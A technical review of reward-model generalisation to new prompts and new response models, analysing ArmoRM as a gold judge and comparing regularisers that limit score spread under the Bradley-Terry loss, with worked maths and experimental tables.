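Two years earlier, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, had also changed prompts and responses separately. They tested one OpenAssistant reward model on pairs of summaries that people had compared. They used machine translation into French, Spanish and German rather than new prompts and new response models. The reward model's accuracy was 72.3% with everything in English, 70.3% with only the prompts translated, 65.7% with only the summaries translated and 64.4% with both translated.

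The pattern resembles the later one, with a small loss from the prompt and a larger loss from the response. This design also deals with part of the difficulty problem, because every condition uses the same pairs and human labels. Translation could still blur the differences that made people prefer one summary over the other. The similar size of the losses is probably a coincidence, because a French version of a familiar summary is new in a very different way from an English answer by a new model.

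LeVine and colleagues also compared the reward model's confidence (the probability it gives to its own choice) with how often it was right. The average gap was 14.5 percentage points in English, 10.8 with translated prompts and 20.0 with translated summaries, so confidence is a poor warning sign for unfamiliar responses. When they randomly replaced, inserted or deleted words instead of translating, accuracy fell faster than confidence on moderately garbled responses. Confidence fell to match accuracy only when the responses were close to nonsense.

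They then tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the scores alone, with a measure borrowed from image classification:

$$S = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_0)} + e^{r(x,y_1)}\big)$$

This worked moderately well. Given one translated and one English case, it told them apart 73% of the time when the summaries were translated, 63% when the prompts were, and 77% when both were, compared with 50% for guessing. In theory, though, a threshold from one reward model may be useless for another, because adding a constant $c(x)$ to both scores changes $S$ by $-c(x)$, and training does not determine that constant.

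### Why new prompts may cost so little

A reward model that did not use the prompt would lose no accuracy on new prompts. A small drop in accuracy on the prompt-disjoint set can therefore mean either that the model applies what it learned to new prompts or that it hardly uses the prompt. LeVine and colleagues found signs that the prompt is hardly used. Even when they replaced the prompts with completely random words, accuracy fell less than they expected. Much of what makes a summary look good can be seen without the source text.

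Scoring the prompt-disjoint responses again with unrelated prompts, as in the earlier test with hidden prompts, would help separate the two explanations.

The prompts in this experiment also weren't very new. Both groups came from a random split of UltraFeedback, so they share the same mix of topics, tasks and phrasing. The 0.3-point loss is good evidence that the reward models hadn't overfit to individual training prompts, but much weaker evidence of how they would score, for instance, medical questions after training on coding requests. Testing that requires a split that holds out a whole task, source or language.

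The reported sizes of the two groups, 51,200 and 12,800, add up to 64,000, but Hong and colleagues had only 62,282 prompts after removing duplicates. The description may contain an error, or as many as 1,718 prompts may be in both groups. Even that much overlap would affect only 13% of the prompt-disjoint set, and correcting for it would leave the average loss at about 0.3 points.

### The limits of ArmoRM as a judge

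A gold reward model makes this design affordable, since labelling several hundred thousand responses by hand would cost far too much. ArmoRM also always gives the same text the same score, so a perfect imitation would be 100% accurate, and disagreement between raters can't explain the missing 15 points in-domain. But the test measures agreement with ArmoRM, which makes its own errors. On the hard conversational pairs of RewardBench, ArmoRM picked the reference answer only 76.8% of the time.

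*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes how ArmoRM computes a score. A network built on Llama-3-8B processes the prompt and response, and a linear layer predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, honesty and verbosity. A second, smaller network processes only the prompt and sets the weight of each rating. The final score is the weighted sum of the ratings.

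Most of the 19 ratings turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity. To counter this, Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each rating $r_i$:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}, \qquad \text{with } \lambda_i \text{ chosen so that } \mathrm{Corr}_{\mathcal{D}}(r_i', r_{\text{verbose}}) = 0$$

The reference data $\mathcal{D}$ was UltraFeedback, so the correction removes the correlation on the corpus that supplied the training pairs, but it may not remove it on responses from Gemma or SmolLM. If ArmoRM has some preference for long answers among those responses, a reward model that had correctly learned from the UltraFeedback pairs to ignore length would get a lower accuracy score for ignoring it.

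ArmoRM's training data also includes responses from the old models, since five of its 19 ratings come from UltraFeedback, according to the ArmoRM model card by Wang and colleagues. ArmoRM, like the reward model under test, therefore has to extrapolate to the new responses but not to the original ones. Part of the five-point fall may come from the two models extrapolating differently, and ArmoRM's labels are not guaranteed to be closer to human judgements.

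ArmoRM's base model, which comes from the Llama family, could matter too. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from their base models, which might help explain why the Llama-3.2-3B reward model overtook its Qwen counterpart on responses from new models. The two smaller models fit this explanation less well, since the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost almost as much as the Qwen one.

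The names of the 19 ratings are a poor guide to what drives the score. In the model card's one worked example, a request for synonyms of "beautiful", code complexity has the largest weight. One forum author audited the ratings individually and found that only one passed a 65% accuracy threshold on 800 pairs from an Anthropic preference dataset, compared with 17 on RewardBench. The audit is weak evidence. Several of the names in it, including "engagement" and "depth", aren't among the 19 on the model card, so its claims about particular ratings are unreliable. It also didn't test the combined score, which Hong and colleagues used. Still, the two counts don't depend on the names, and the gap between them is a reason to check a gold model on the kind of data it will label.

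A direct check would be to have people judge one sample of response pairs from the old models and another from the new ones, then compare how often ArmoRM agrees with the human judgments in each sample. With 1,000 pairs per sample, the standard error of the difference would be about two percentage points, small enough to detect a fall as large as the one in the table.

### Rules for a clean split

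Duplicates should be removed before the data is split. Hong and colleagues dropped repeated prompts and prompts where at least two of the four responses were identical, which removed 1,684 of 63,966 rows. Exact matching misses prompts that differ by one word, so a similarity search is worth adding. All pairs from a prompt and its near-duplicates should go on the same side of the split.

It is better to hold out response models by family than individually. The original pool contains three sizes each of WizardLM and Llama-2-Chat, and holding out one size while training on the other two would leave much of the style in the training data. Models with different names may also share a style if one was fine-tuned on the other's answers.

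The same applies to the judge. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses ArmoRM and other reward models as stand-ins for human preference, and excludes six language models whose responses appeared in the judges' training data. Four new response models would meet this standard if none of ArmoRM's training data came from them, but the 17 original ones can't. If the original models have to stay in the comparison, using a second judge with different training data and a different base model at least shows whether the result depends on ArmoRM.

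If people supplied the labels, the test should hold out whole groups of raters as well as individual raters. Verhoeven and colleagues found a large loss for one recruitment wave, which a random split of pairs would have hidden. The four-way design has no equivalent test because ArmoRM supplied all the labels.

Evaluations should use several training seeds and report the spread for every test set. They should also vary the held-out response models. The response-disjoint set has 51,200 prompts but only four new models, and a different four could give a different drop in accuracy however many prompts they answer. Rotating the held-out families, or at least reporting accuracy for each pair of new models, shows whether one unusual model causes most of the drop.

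Finally, engineers should set aside one group of response models until all tuning is finished. If they choose the learning rate, the number of training steps or a regulariser by accuracy on the response-disjoint set, they fit those choices to the four models in that set. They then need responses from two more models to measure how well the choices work on new models.

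## Why scores spread during training, and the penalties that limit them

Hong and colleagues found that their reward models lost accuracy on responses from new models, and they attribute this to the Bradley-Terry loss. In their account, the loss keeps pushing scores apart long after the model has ordered the training pairs correctly. This spreads out the network's hidden states (the vectors $h$ from which it computes scores), and the model then scores unfamiliar responses badly. The first step follows algebraically from the loss, but the later steps are harder to establish. Those later steps matter for anyone deciding whether to add a score penalty and which one to use.

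### The margin has no finite optimum

For a pair with margin $\Delta$, the loss and its slope are

$$\ell(\Delta) = \log\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right), \qquad \ell'(\Delta) = -\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss always falls as the margin grows, from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8, but it never reaches zero.

If a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling its output weights $W$ doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair. Continuing to scale $W$ up brings the loss as close to zero as one likes, so no finite setting of the weights minimises it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this argument in a proof about reward models with frozen hidden states. Only the output weights are trained in that case, so reward modelling becomes logistic regression on the differences $h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)$.

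Scores can grow without bound even when no neural network is involved. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) fits one free score to each of several candidates, using comparisons that form a tree. A tree has no cycles, so some ranking always agrees with every comparison, and the best-fitting scores diverge to infinity. The paper credits this result to Ford (1957) and adds a penalty on the squared scores to keep them finite.

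Misordered pairs act as a brake. Suppose all margins have the same size $m$ and the model orders a share $a$ of its training pairs correctly. The average loss is $a\,\ell(m) + (1-a)\,\ell(-m)$, which is lowest at

$$m = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The margin that minimises the training loss rises from 1.73 at 85% training accuracy to 4.60 at 99% and 6.91 at 99.9%. A reward model that memorises the exceptions to its rules therefore also removes a limit on how far its scores spread. Preference corpora make this easy, because most pairs carry a single label. If two raters would have disagreed about a pair, the corpus contains only one of their votes, and the model can widen the margin as if the choice had been unanimous.

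In real training runs, the margins stay finite. When gradient descent acts on a single margin $\Delta$, the slope of the loss shrinks roughly as $e^{-\Delta}$, so going from 4 to 8 takes about 50 times as long as going from 0 to 4. The final spread of the scores depends mostly on how long training lasted and how many pairs the model still gets wrong.

Weight decay, the standard way to keep a network's weights small, does little to limit the spread of scores in one pass over the training data. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a family of open language models from China, lists a weight decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of at most $10^{-5}$ for its reward models. The AdamW optimiser shrinks each weight by the product of the two at every step, which is at most one part in ten million. Ten thousand steps would remove at most about 0.1% of a weight.

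Several popular variants of the loss slow the growth without stopping it. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which describes how a team trained a set of open reward models, includes one that divides the margin by a temperature $T$ before applying the sigmoid. A model can undo this by multiplying its scores by $T$. Another variant, the focal loss, gives easy pairs less weight. The form that *Skywork-Reward* credits to InternLM2 multiplies the loss on a correctly ordered pair by $(2\sigma(-\Delta))^\gamma$. With InternLM2's setting of $\gamma = 2$, the factor at a margin of 2 is 0.057, which reduces the loss from 0.127 to 0.007. The training signal from easy pairs fades much sooner, but increasing the margin still always lowers the loss.

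### From wide margins to spread-out hidden states

Hong and colleagues write the score as a product of three factors:

$$r(x,y) = \lVert W\rVert\,\lVert h(x,y)\rVert\cos\theta$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length (norm) of a vector and $\theta$ is the angle between the output weights and the hidden state. They observed that $\lVert W\rVert$ stays near one throughout training, and the cosine can't exceed one. They argue that the ever wider margins must therefore come from the hidden states' norms, and that some responses end up with much longer hidden states than others. They consider excessive spread in these norms the main source of overfitting.

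The norm of the output weights, $\lVert W\rVert$, stays near one because developers initialise it there and train with a small learning rate. Hong and colleagues draw each of the $H$ output weights from a normal distribution with variance $1/(H+1)$, which gives an expected squared norm of $H/(H+1)$. With an Adam-type optimiser, each step changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. Their learning rate for the 3-billion-parameter models peaks at $3\times10^{-6}$ and decays to zero, and one pass over 51,200 pairs in batches of 128 takes 400 steps. If $H$ is 2,048, the whole weight vector can move by only about 0.03 during that pass. A higher learning rate on the output layer would let $\lVert W\rVert$ grow, and the argument's first premise would no longer hold.

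A bigger gap in the argument is that scores can also grow through the cosine of the angle between $W$ and $h$. Hong and colleagues plot average norms between about 91 and 93 in one panel and between 174 and 186 in another. If $\lVert W\rVert$ is 1 and $\lVert h\rVert$ is 92, a score of 3 needs a cosine of only 0.033, so the score could grow tenfold through the angle alone. Training can double a score from 3 to 6 by pushing the hidden state three units along $W$, which lengthens it from 92 to 92.15. Wider margins therefore don't force the norms apart, at least not at these sizes. Llama and Qwen networks also rescale the hidden state just before the output layer, which limits how much its norm can vary.

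The same plots show differences of at most about 2% and 7%. A 7% increase would turn a score of 3 into 3.2, which would reorder only close pairs. Averages can hide a wider spread among individual responses, so these figures don't refute the hypothesis. But they make the norms more likely to be a symptom of some other change in the network than a direct cause of the errors.

A simple test could separate the two possibilities by rescaling every hidden state in a trained reward model to the same length before applying $W$, then measuring accuracy on responses from new models again. If the spread in norms causes the errors, accuracy should recover. Hong and colleagues trained a model with normalised scores, but that changes what the model learns as well as how it scores.

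### Effective rank

Their second piece of evidence concerns how many directions the hidden states occupy. Put the hidden states of many responses into a matrix, one per row, and let $s_1, s_2, \dots$ be its singular values, which measure how much of the data lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

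Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. If one is 90% of their sum and the other 10%, the effective rank is 1.38.

Hong and colleagues compared two 8-billion-parameter reward models on Skywork's preference data, which both had trained on, and on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs that often differ only subtly.

| Reward model | Training data | New data (RM-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
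| Plain Bradley-Terry | 23.3 | 33.8 |
| With their score penalty | 33.5 | 33.6 |

They read the jump in the first row as a sign of overfitting. The plain model compresses its training data into fewer directions than it needs for new data, while the penalised model uses a similar number for both.

The comparison isn't controlled, though. Hong and colleagues trained the penalised model themselves but used the Skywork team's published checkpoint as the plain model. Any difference between the two teams' starting models, learning rates or training lengths could affect the result. A longer run alone might compress the training data more. The two models also have almost the same effective rank on new data, so the measurement doesn't show that the plain model represents unfamiliar responses less richly. Two runs identical except for the penalty would be much better evidence.

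Effective rank doesn't depend on the size of the hidden states, because multiplying every hidden state by ten multiplies every singular value by ten and leaves each $p_i$ unchanged. If the result in the table holds up, it is evidence that the penalty changed which features the model uses, but it provides little evidence about the norms of the hidden states.

### Scale alone cannot be the overfitting

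Multiplying every score by the same positive constant doesn't change how the responses are ranked. A reward model with margins of 8 has the same accuracy and Kendall's tau as a scaled copy with margins of 2. Large scores therefore can't by themselves explain why a reward model ranks new responses badly.

Scale does affect the loss and the model's confidence. Take the model above that reached 99% on its training pairs and spread its margins to 4.60. If it orders 85% of new pairs correctly with the same margins, its average loss on them is 0.70, slightly worse than the 0.69 of a coin toss. Shrinking all the margins to 1.73 would lower the loss to 0.42 without changing the order of a single pair. An engineer who watches only the validation loss will see dramatic overfitting here, and dividing the scores by 2.7 would cure it. (Scale also matters once a policy trains on the scores, since doubling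 every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.)

The argument for score penalties is that they act during training and change which features are worth learning, so they do more than shrink a finished model's scores.

For example, suppose a score is $w_c$ times the quality of the content plus $w_s$ times a stylistic feature. In every training pair, the chosen response is one unit better on content, so content alone orders every pair correctly. The chosen response also has one unit more of the stylistic feature in 80% of the pairs and one unit less in the other 20%. The margins are therefore $w_c + w_s$ in the larger group and $w_c - w_s$ in the smaller one.

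Plain gradient descent from zero learns both features, because the style helps in most pairs. By the time the larger group's margin reaches 4, the smaller group's is 2.55, so $w_c = 3.28$ and $w_s = 0.72$. Suppose a new language model writes a response that is one unit better on content but has five units less of the familiar style. Its margin over the alternative is $3.28 - 5 \times 0.72$, or about −0.3, so the reward model scores the worse response higher.

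A penalty of 0.01 times the mean squared score, with the scores in each pair centred on zero, reduces margins more strongly in the larger group, where they are wider. After the same amount of training with this penalty, $w_c$ is 3.02, $w_s$ is 0.55, and the margin on the new pair is about +0.3. With enough further training, both groups settle at the same margin, which requires $w_s$ to be zero.

The example depends on the corpus containing pairs in which the chosen response has less of the style, and on content being able to explain those pairs. If the chosen response had more of the style in every pair, the penalty would limit $w_c + w_s$ but not determine how the total is split between them. In the example, the plain loss would also eventually reduce the style's relative weight, since $w_s$ levels off at 0.69 while $w_c$ keeps growing, but that could take a very long run.

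The penalty barely affects a shortcut that produces only modest margins. For the word counter in the earlier 70% example, the same penalty at 0.01 lowers the best margin only from 0.85 to 0.83. Counting words still lowers the loss by 0.08, while the penalty adds about 0.002. Score penalties act mainly on pairs the model already orders with wide margins, where several cues agree, and the margins from a moderately predictive artifact can stay well below that range.

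### Penalties that centre the scores and penalties that shrink them

Three penalties with similar formulas appear in this literature. Each squares some combination of scores and adds the result, times a weight $\lambda$, to the Bradley-Terry loss. Take a batch of $n$ pairs, which has $2n$ scores $r_i$ with average $\bar r$:

| Penalty | Formula | Gradient for one score |
|---|---|---|
| Batch mean | $\bar r^{\,2}$ | $\bar r / n$ |
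| Pair sum | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}} (r_c + r_r)^2$ | $2(r_c + r_r)/n$ |
| Mean square | $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i r_i^2$ | $r_i / n$ |

The batch-mean penalty has the same gradient with respect to every score in the batch, so it can't change any margin directly. The pair-sum penalty has the same gradient with respect to both scores in a pair, so it doesn't directly change that pair's margin either. The mean-square penalty pulls each score towards zero in proportion to its size, which narrows the margin between a positive and a negative score.

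Some batches of two pairs make the differences concrete, with the chosen score first in each pair:

| Batch | Batch mean | Pair sum | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, −6), (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 18.5 |
| (6, 4), (−4, −6) | 0 | 100 | 26 |
| (3, 1), (3, 1) | 4 | 16 | 5 |

The top row has one very large margin, which only the mean-square penalty registers. The middle row has two ordinary margins of 2, but the two prompts have very different offsets, +5 and −5. The offsets cancel in the batch mean but not in the pair sums. In the bottom row, both pairs share an offset of 2, which all the penalties register.

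An identity connects the last two columns. For any pair, $r_c^2 + r_r^2 = \tfrac12(r_c+r_r)^2 + \tfrac12\Delta^2$, and averaging over the batch gives

$$\text{mean square} = \tfrac14\,(\text{pair sum}) + \tfrac14\,(\text{average of } \Delta^2)$$

For the middle row this is $25 + 1 = 26$, and for the top row it is $0 + 18.5$. The mean-square penalty is therefore the sum of a quarter of the pair-sum penalty and a separate term that penalises wide margins. Only the second term limits the range of the scores. The batch-mean and pair-sum penalties set a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine.

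The batch-mean penalty constrains only the average offset across a batch, so the offsets of individual prompts can still differ, more so in larger batches. With a single pair per batch, the formula equals a quarter of the pair-sum penalty. In a batch of 128 pairs, the offsets mostly cancel in the average. Code that computes the penalty separately on each processor applies it to batches smaller than the nominal size.

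Much of the offset the penalty removes may come from the random initial output weights. With 2,048 weights drawn from the distribution Hong and colleagues used and a hidden state of norm 92, the starting score has a standard deviation of about 2. Hidden states usually share a large common component, so many responses start with a similar offset. The Bradley-Terry gradient doesn't correct this offset because it pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down by equal amounts.

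The **pair-sum penalty** pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of reward-model ensembles, uses it to make scores from different reward models comparable, not to limit margins. An ensemble might take the lowest or the median of several models' scores for a response, which is meaningless if each model's scores for the prompt include a different constant $c(x)$. The penalty removes most of the freedom in $c(x)$.

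The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised. This would reward large sums, so it must be a slip. A correct implementation subtracts the penalty from the likelihood or adds it to the loss. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models for images and text, gives the correct version in pseudocode, adding the average of $(r_c + r_r)^2$ to the loss. The penalty is meant to centre both rewards around zero, though a pair scored 6 and −6 incurs no penalty. The final *BaseReward* model omits it because benchmark scores generally fell as its weight rose.

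**Mean square.** This penalty gives the margin a finite optimum. For a pair with scores $\Delta/2$ and $-\Delta/2$, the total is $\ell(\Delta) + \lambda\Delta^2/4$, which is lowest where

$$\sigma(-\Delta) = \frac{\lambda\Delta}{2}$$

The margin stops growing near 5.8 when $\lambda$ is 0.001, near 3.9 when it is 0.01 and near 2.1 when it is 0.1, so each tenfold increase in $\lambda$ lowers the limit by a little under two. Summing the squares within each pair instead of averaging them would double the effective weight, so a value of $\lambda$ copied from another codebase may give a penalty of a different strength.

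A penalty of this kind can be too strong. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* uses a penalty equal to the sum of squared scores divided by $2C$, and finds that results worsen when $C$ falls below 1 and level off above it. At $C = 1$, the margin for an isolated comparison would settle at just 0.68. The method fits a handful of free scores with no network, so the threshold doesn't carry over to reward models.

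### Which penalty did Hong and colleagues use?

Hong and colleagues' description of their method, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, fits two different penalties. Their formula (equation 25) squares the average score in the batch, which is the batch-mean penalty. Their gradient (equation 28) is the individual score divided by the batch size. That is the gradient of the mean-square penalty, apart from a possible factor of two that depends on whether the batch size counts pairs or responses. The gradient of equation 25 would contain the batch average instead of the individual score.

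The paper's wording also supports both readings. In one sentence, the abstract of Hong and colleagues' ICML version describes the method as centring each batch's sum on zero and as constraining rewards of abnormally large magnitude. The batch-mean penalty does only the first, because equal and opposite scores, such as 6 and −6, sum to zero however far apart they are.

The trained models' scores don't settle the question, because they are consistent with either penalty. During policy training with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models, the average reward rose within a band from about 1 to 3 under the plain model and from about −0.75 to 1 under the penalised one. The offset is mostly gone and the range is only slightly narrower, as the batch-mean penalty would predict. But the mean-square penalty exerts exactly the same force on a shared offset, and at the weight of 0.001 used for these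 reward models, it would also hardly restrain margins below about 5.8.

It is therefore unclear which penalty produced the paper's results. The paper announces a code release, and the line that computes the penalty would show which one was used. Running that line on a batch with the score pairs (6, −6) and (1, −1) would distinguish the two, since the batch-mean penalty returns 0 and the mean-square penalty returns 18.5.

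Which penalty Hong and colleagues used affects how to explain any improvement. If they trained with the mean-square penalty, their results are evidence about whether limiting scores changes which features the model learns. If they trained with the batch-mean penalty, nothing acted directly on the margins, and any gain in accuracy had to come through the weights shared across responses. Someone who wants to limit the range of scores should implement the mean-square formula explicitly, and treat it as a possible variant of the published method until the code confirms that the two match.

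### A hard limit on each score

InternLM2's developers used a logarithmic barrier, which becomes infinitely steep at the edge of an allowed range. For a score $x$, the penalty and its gradient are

$$-\big(\log(x+5) + \log(5-x)\big), \qquad \frac{2x}{25-x^2}$$

The report gives the range as −5 to 5 and the default weight as 0.02, which the team chose after preliminary experiments. The barrier's gradient is zero at $x=0$, 0.9 at $x=4$ and 9.9 at $x=4.9$, so it has little effect on small scores and a very strong effect just before the limit.

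Its stated purpose was to make scores consistent across reward models. The team trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm whose settings depend on the size of the rewards, and didn't want to retune those settings for each new reward model. The report mentions overfitting separately, as the reason for training on the data only once.

Scores usually settle well inside the limits. If the penalty is averaged over the responses and combined with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, a pair of scores centred on zero settles at about ±2.8, a margin of about 5.7. InternLM2 combined the penalty with the focal loss, whose gradient fades sooner as the margin grows, and the same calculation gives a margin of about 3.0.

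The formula is undefined outside the range because it would require the logarithm of a negative number. A randomly initialised output layer can produce scores beyond ±5 on the first batch, so an implementation needs to start with smaller output weights or clip the scores. The barrier also constrains scores only for responses in the training data. The output layer is still linear, so it can give a score of 9 to a response unlike any of them.

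### Changing the target instead of adding a penalty

The remaining methods replace or reshape the Bradley-Terry loss.

The hinge loss is $\max(0,\, m-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the margin and $m$ is the target margin. *Skywork-Reward* lists a loss of this type among the variants its team tried, and describes it as encouraging a separation of at least $m$. The slope with respect to $\Delta$ is −1 below $m$ and 0 above it, so a pair that reaches the target stops contributing to training. The loss therefore has a finite optimum even when the model can order every pair. But it doesn't shrink margins that exceed the target. If training on other pairs raises a pair's margin to 20, its loss is still zero. The hinge also leaves the zero point of the scores as free as before. With no other constraint on the size of the scores, doubling $m$ mostly doubles them.

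**Normalised margin.** Another approach divides the margin by the size of the scores, so that inflating them gains nothing. Hong and colleagues adapted theirs from logit normalisation, a remedy for overconfident classifiers. One way to write such a loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(u), \qquad u = \frac{r_c - r_r}{\tau\sqrt{r_c^2+r_r^2}}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. The pairs (6, −6) and (0.1, −0.1) have the same $u$ and therefore the same loss. The gradient with respect to the scores is zero along the direction that scales both of them, and it vanishes completely when $r_r = -r_c$ and the chosen score is positive. There $u$ reaches its maximum of $\sqrt2/\tau$, so at $\tau=1$ the loss can't fall below 0.22.

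This version also sets a zero point. The pair (6, 4) has the same margin as (1, −1), but its $u$ is 0.28 instead of 1.41, so training will centre its scores around zero. The margin can no longer express confidence, because a clear-cut pair and a close one can both reach the maximum $u$ at any size of score.

**Label smoothing.** This method treats each label as if it had a small chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The loss and its slope are

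$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \sigma(\Delta) - (1-\varepsilon)$$

The slope of the loss is zero at $\Delta = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 4.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Beyond that point the loss rises, so it narrows wide margins, which the hinge does not do. Both losses depend only on the difference between the scores, so neither determines where zero falls on the score scale.

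Rater agreement suggests a value for $\varepsilon$. If each of InstructGPT's contractors independently made the wrong choice at the same rate on every pair, their 73% agreement would imply an error rate of about 16%, and smoothing at that level would keep the margin from growing past 1.65. But disagreement is concentrated in close pairs, so a uniform 16% would overstate the error rate on clear ones. Hong and colleagues didn't include label smoothing in their comparison, although its formula is unambiguous and gives a finite margin.

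They also included a loss that is a useful contrast to the penalties, because they expected it to increase the dispersion of the hidden states. It adds $-\log\sigma(r_c) - \log\sigma(-r_r)$ to the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes each chosen score above zero and each rejected score below it, without limit. This fixes the zero point but also pushes the scores further apart.

The margin at which a centred pair settles puts these methods on one scale:

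| Method | Setting | Margin | Sets a zero point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | | No limit | No |
| Batch mean | Any $\lambda$ | No limit | One for the batch |
| Pair sum | Any $\lambda$ | No limit | One for each pair |
| Mean square | $\lambda = 0.001$ | 5.8 | Yes |
| Mean square | $\lambda = 0.01$ | 3.9 | Yes |
| Log barrier, range ±5 | $\lambda = 0.02$ | 5.7 | Yes |
| Hinge | $m = 1$ | 1 or more | No |
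| Normalised margin | $\tau = 1$ | Any size | Yes |
| Label smoothing | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 4.6 | No |
| Label smoothing | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 2.2 | No |

An experiment that tries each regulariser at one arbitrary setting cannot separate the effect of its form from the effect of its strength. A mean-square penalty at 0.001 permits margins more than twice as wide as label smoothing at 0.1 does, so a difference in accuracy between them could come from either. The comparison is fairer if both methods are set to stop a pair at the same margin. Label smoothing at 0.02 and a mean-square penalty at 0.01, for instance, both stop it at 3.9. Any remaining difference would have to come from how the two methods treat the zero point and pairs that have not yet reached that margin.

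## What score penalties changed in experiments

Hong and colleagues trained reward models from four base models, using five different losses on each and the same 51,200 pairs throughout. They tested every reward model on the same four test sets, so the comparison between losses doesn't depend on whether responses from new models are harder to rank. Adding their penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss raised accuracy in almost every case, but never by more than about 1.2 percentage points.

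### The penalty on the four test sets

Each cell gives the result with the plain loss, then with the penalty at a weight of $\lambda = 0.001$. The first column is pair accuracy and the others are Kendall's tau.

| Base model | In-domain | Prompt-disjoint | Response-disjoint | Mutual-disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.3% → 81.3% | 0.616 → 0.620 | 0.512 → 0.525 | 0.507 → 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.2% → 84.2% | 0.684 → 0.685 | 0.560 → 0.562 | 0.557 → 0.557 |
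| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.8% → 84.9% | 0.679 → 0.702 | 0.620 → 0.640 | 0.609 → 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.0% → 85.4% | 0.705 → 0.720 | 0.592 → 0.599 | 0.587 → 0.611 |

Halving a change in tau gives the change in pair accuracy. The smallest Llama model gained 0.2 points on new prompts, 0.7 on responses from new models and 0.7 when both were new. The smaller Qwen model gained 0.1 points or less on every test. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 1.0 to 1.2 points on the three disjoint sets, and the Qwen model of the same size gained 0.8, 0.4 and 1.2.

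The penalty raised accuracy by an average of about 0.5 points both on new prompts and on responses from new models. Without the penalty, new prompts had lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, while new response models had lowered it by 5.3. With the penalty, the drop from in-domain to response-disjoint accuracy was still 4.9 points, so the penalty did not remove whatever causes most of that drop. The penalty probably did not work mainly by stopping reward models from relying on the style of familiar response models, because most of the gain should then have appeared on the response-disjoint set.

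One entry in the table looks odd because the penalised 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had a higher tau on the mutual-disjoint set, where both prompts and response models were new (0.611), than on the response-disjoint set, where only the response models were new (0.599). In the other 19 combinations of base model and loss, the mutual-disjoint tau is never more than 0.0014 above the response-disjoint tau. The 0.611 may be a typing error or come from an unusual run, and the largest gain in the table, 1.2 points on the mutual-disjoint set, depends on it. The same model gained only 0.4 points on the response-disjoint set.

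### Could the gains be noise?

The penalised model scored higher in 15 of the 16 comparisons and 0.02 points lower in the other. The four results for each base model come from the same trained reward models and tend to rise and fall together, so there are only four independent comparisons. If the penalty did nothing, all four would favour it on the mutual-disjoint set by chance about one time in 16.

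The spread between training runs would show whether the gains exceed chance, but Hong and colleagues don't report it or say whether each figure is an average over their four seeds. If accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two four-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.35 points, and the larger Llama model's one-point gains would be hard to explain by chance. If each figure came from a single run, the standard error would be 0.7 points, and no gain in the table would be clearly distinguishable from zero.

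The small size of the penalty is another reason for caution. If the experiment used the batch-mean penalty, it put no direct pressure on margins. If it used the mean-square penalty, a weight of 0.001 cancels less than 1% of the Bradley-Terry loss's gradient on a pair with a margin of 2 and about 11% at a margin of 4. It would be surprising if such a weak penalty improved accuracy by a full point in a single pass of 400 steps, though it is possible because the weights are shared across responses and small gradients in a consistent direction add up.

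Hong and colleagues observe that the gain grows with model size within each family. Their table supports this, but includes only two sizes per family, and they trained the larger models with a lower learning rate ($3\times10^{-6}$ instead of $5\times10^{-6}$). Size has a much larger effect than the penalty. With the plain loss, moving from the 1-billion- to the 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised mutual-disjoint accuracy by 5.1 points.

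The results also only weakly support the idea that the penalty works by evening out hidden-state norms. These norms varied by up to about 7% in the larger Qwen model and about 2% in the larger Llama model. If this variation caused the errors, the Qwen model should have had more to gain from the penalty, yet on responses from new models it gained less than half as much as the Llama model.

### The other losses

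The table shows how each loss changed pair accuracy relative to plain Bradley-Terry, in percentage points averaged over the four base models.

| Loss | In-domain | Prompt-disjoint | Response-disjoint | Mutual-disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their penalty | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Hinge | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Loss that widens margins | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| Normalised margin | −2.8 | −2.5 | −3.7 | −3.5 |

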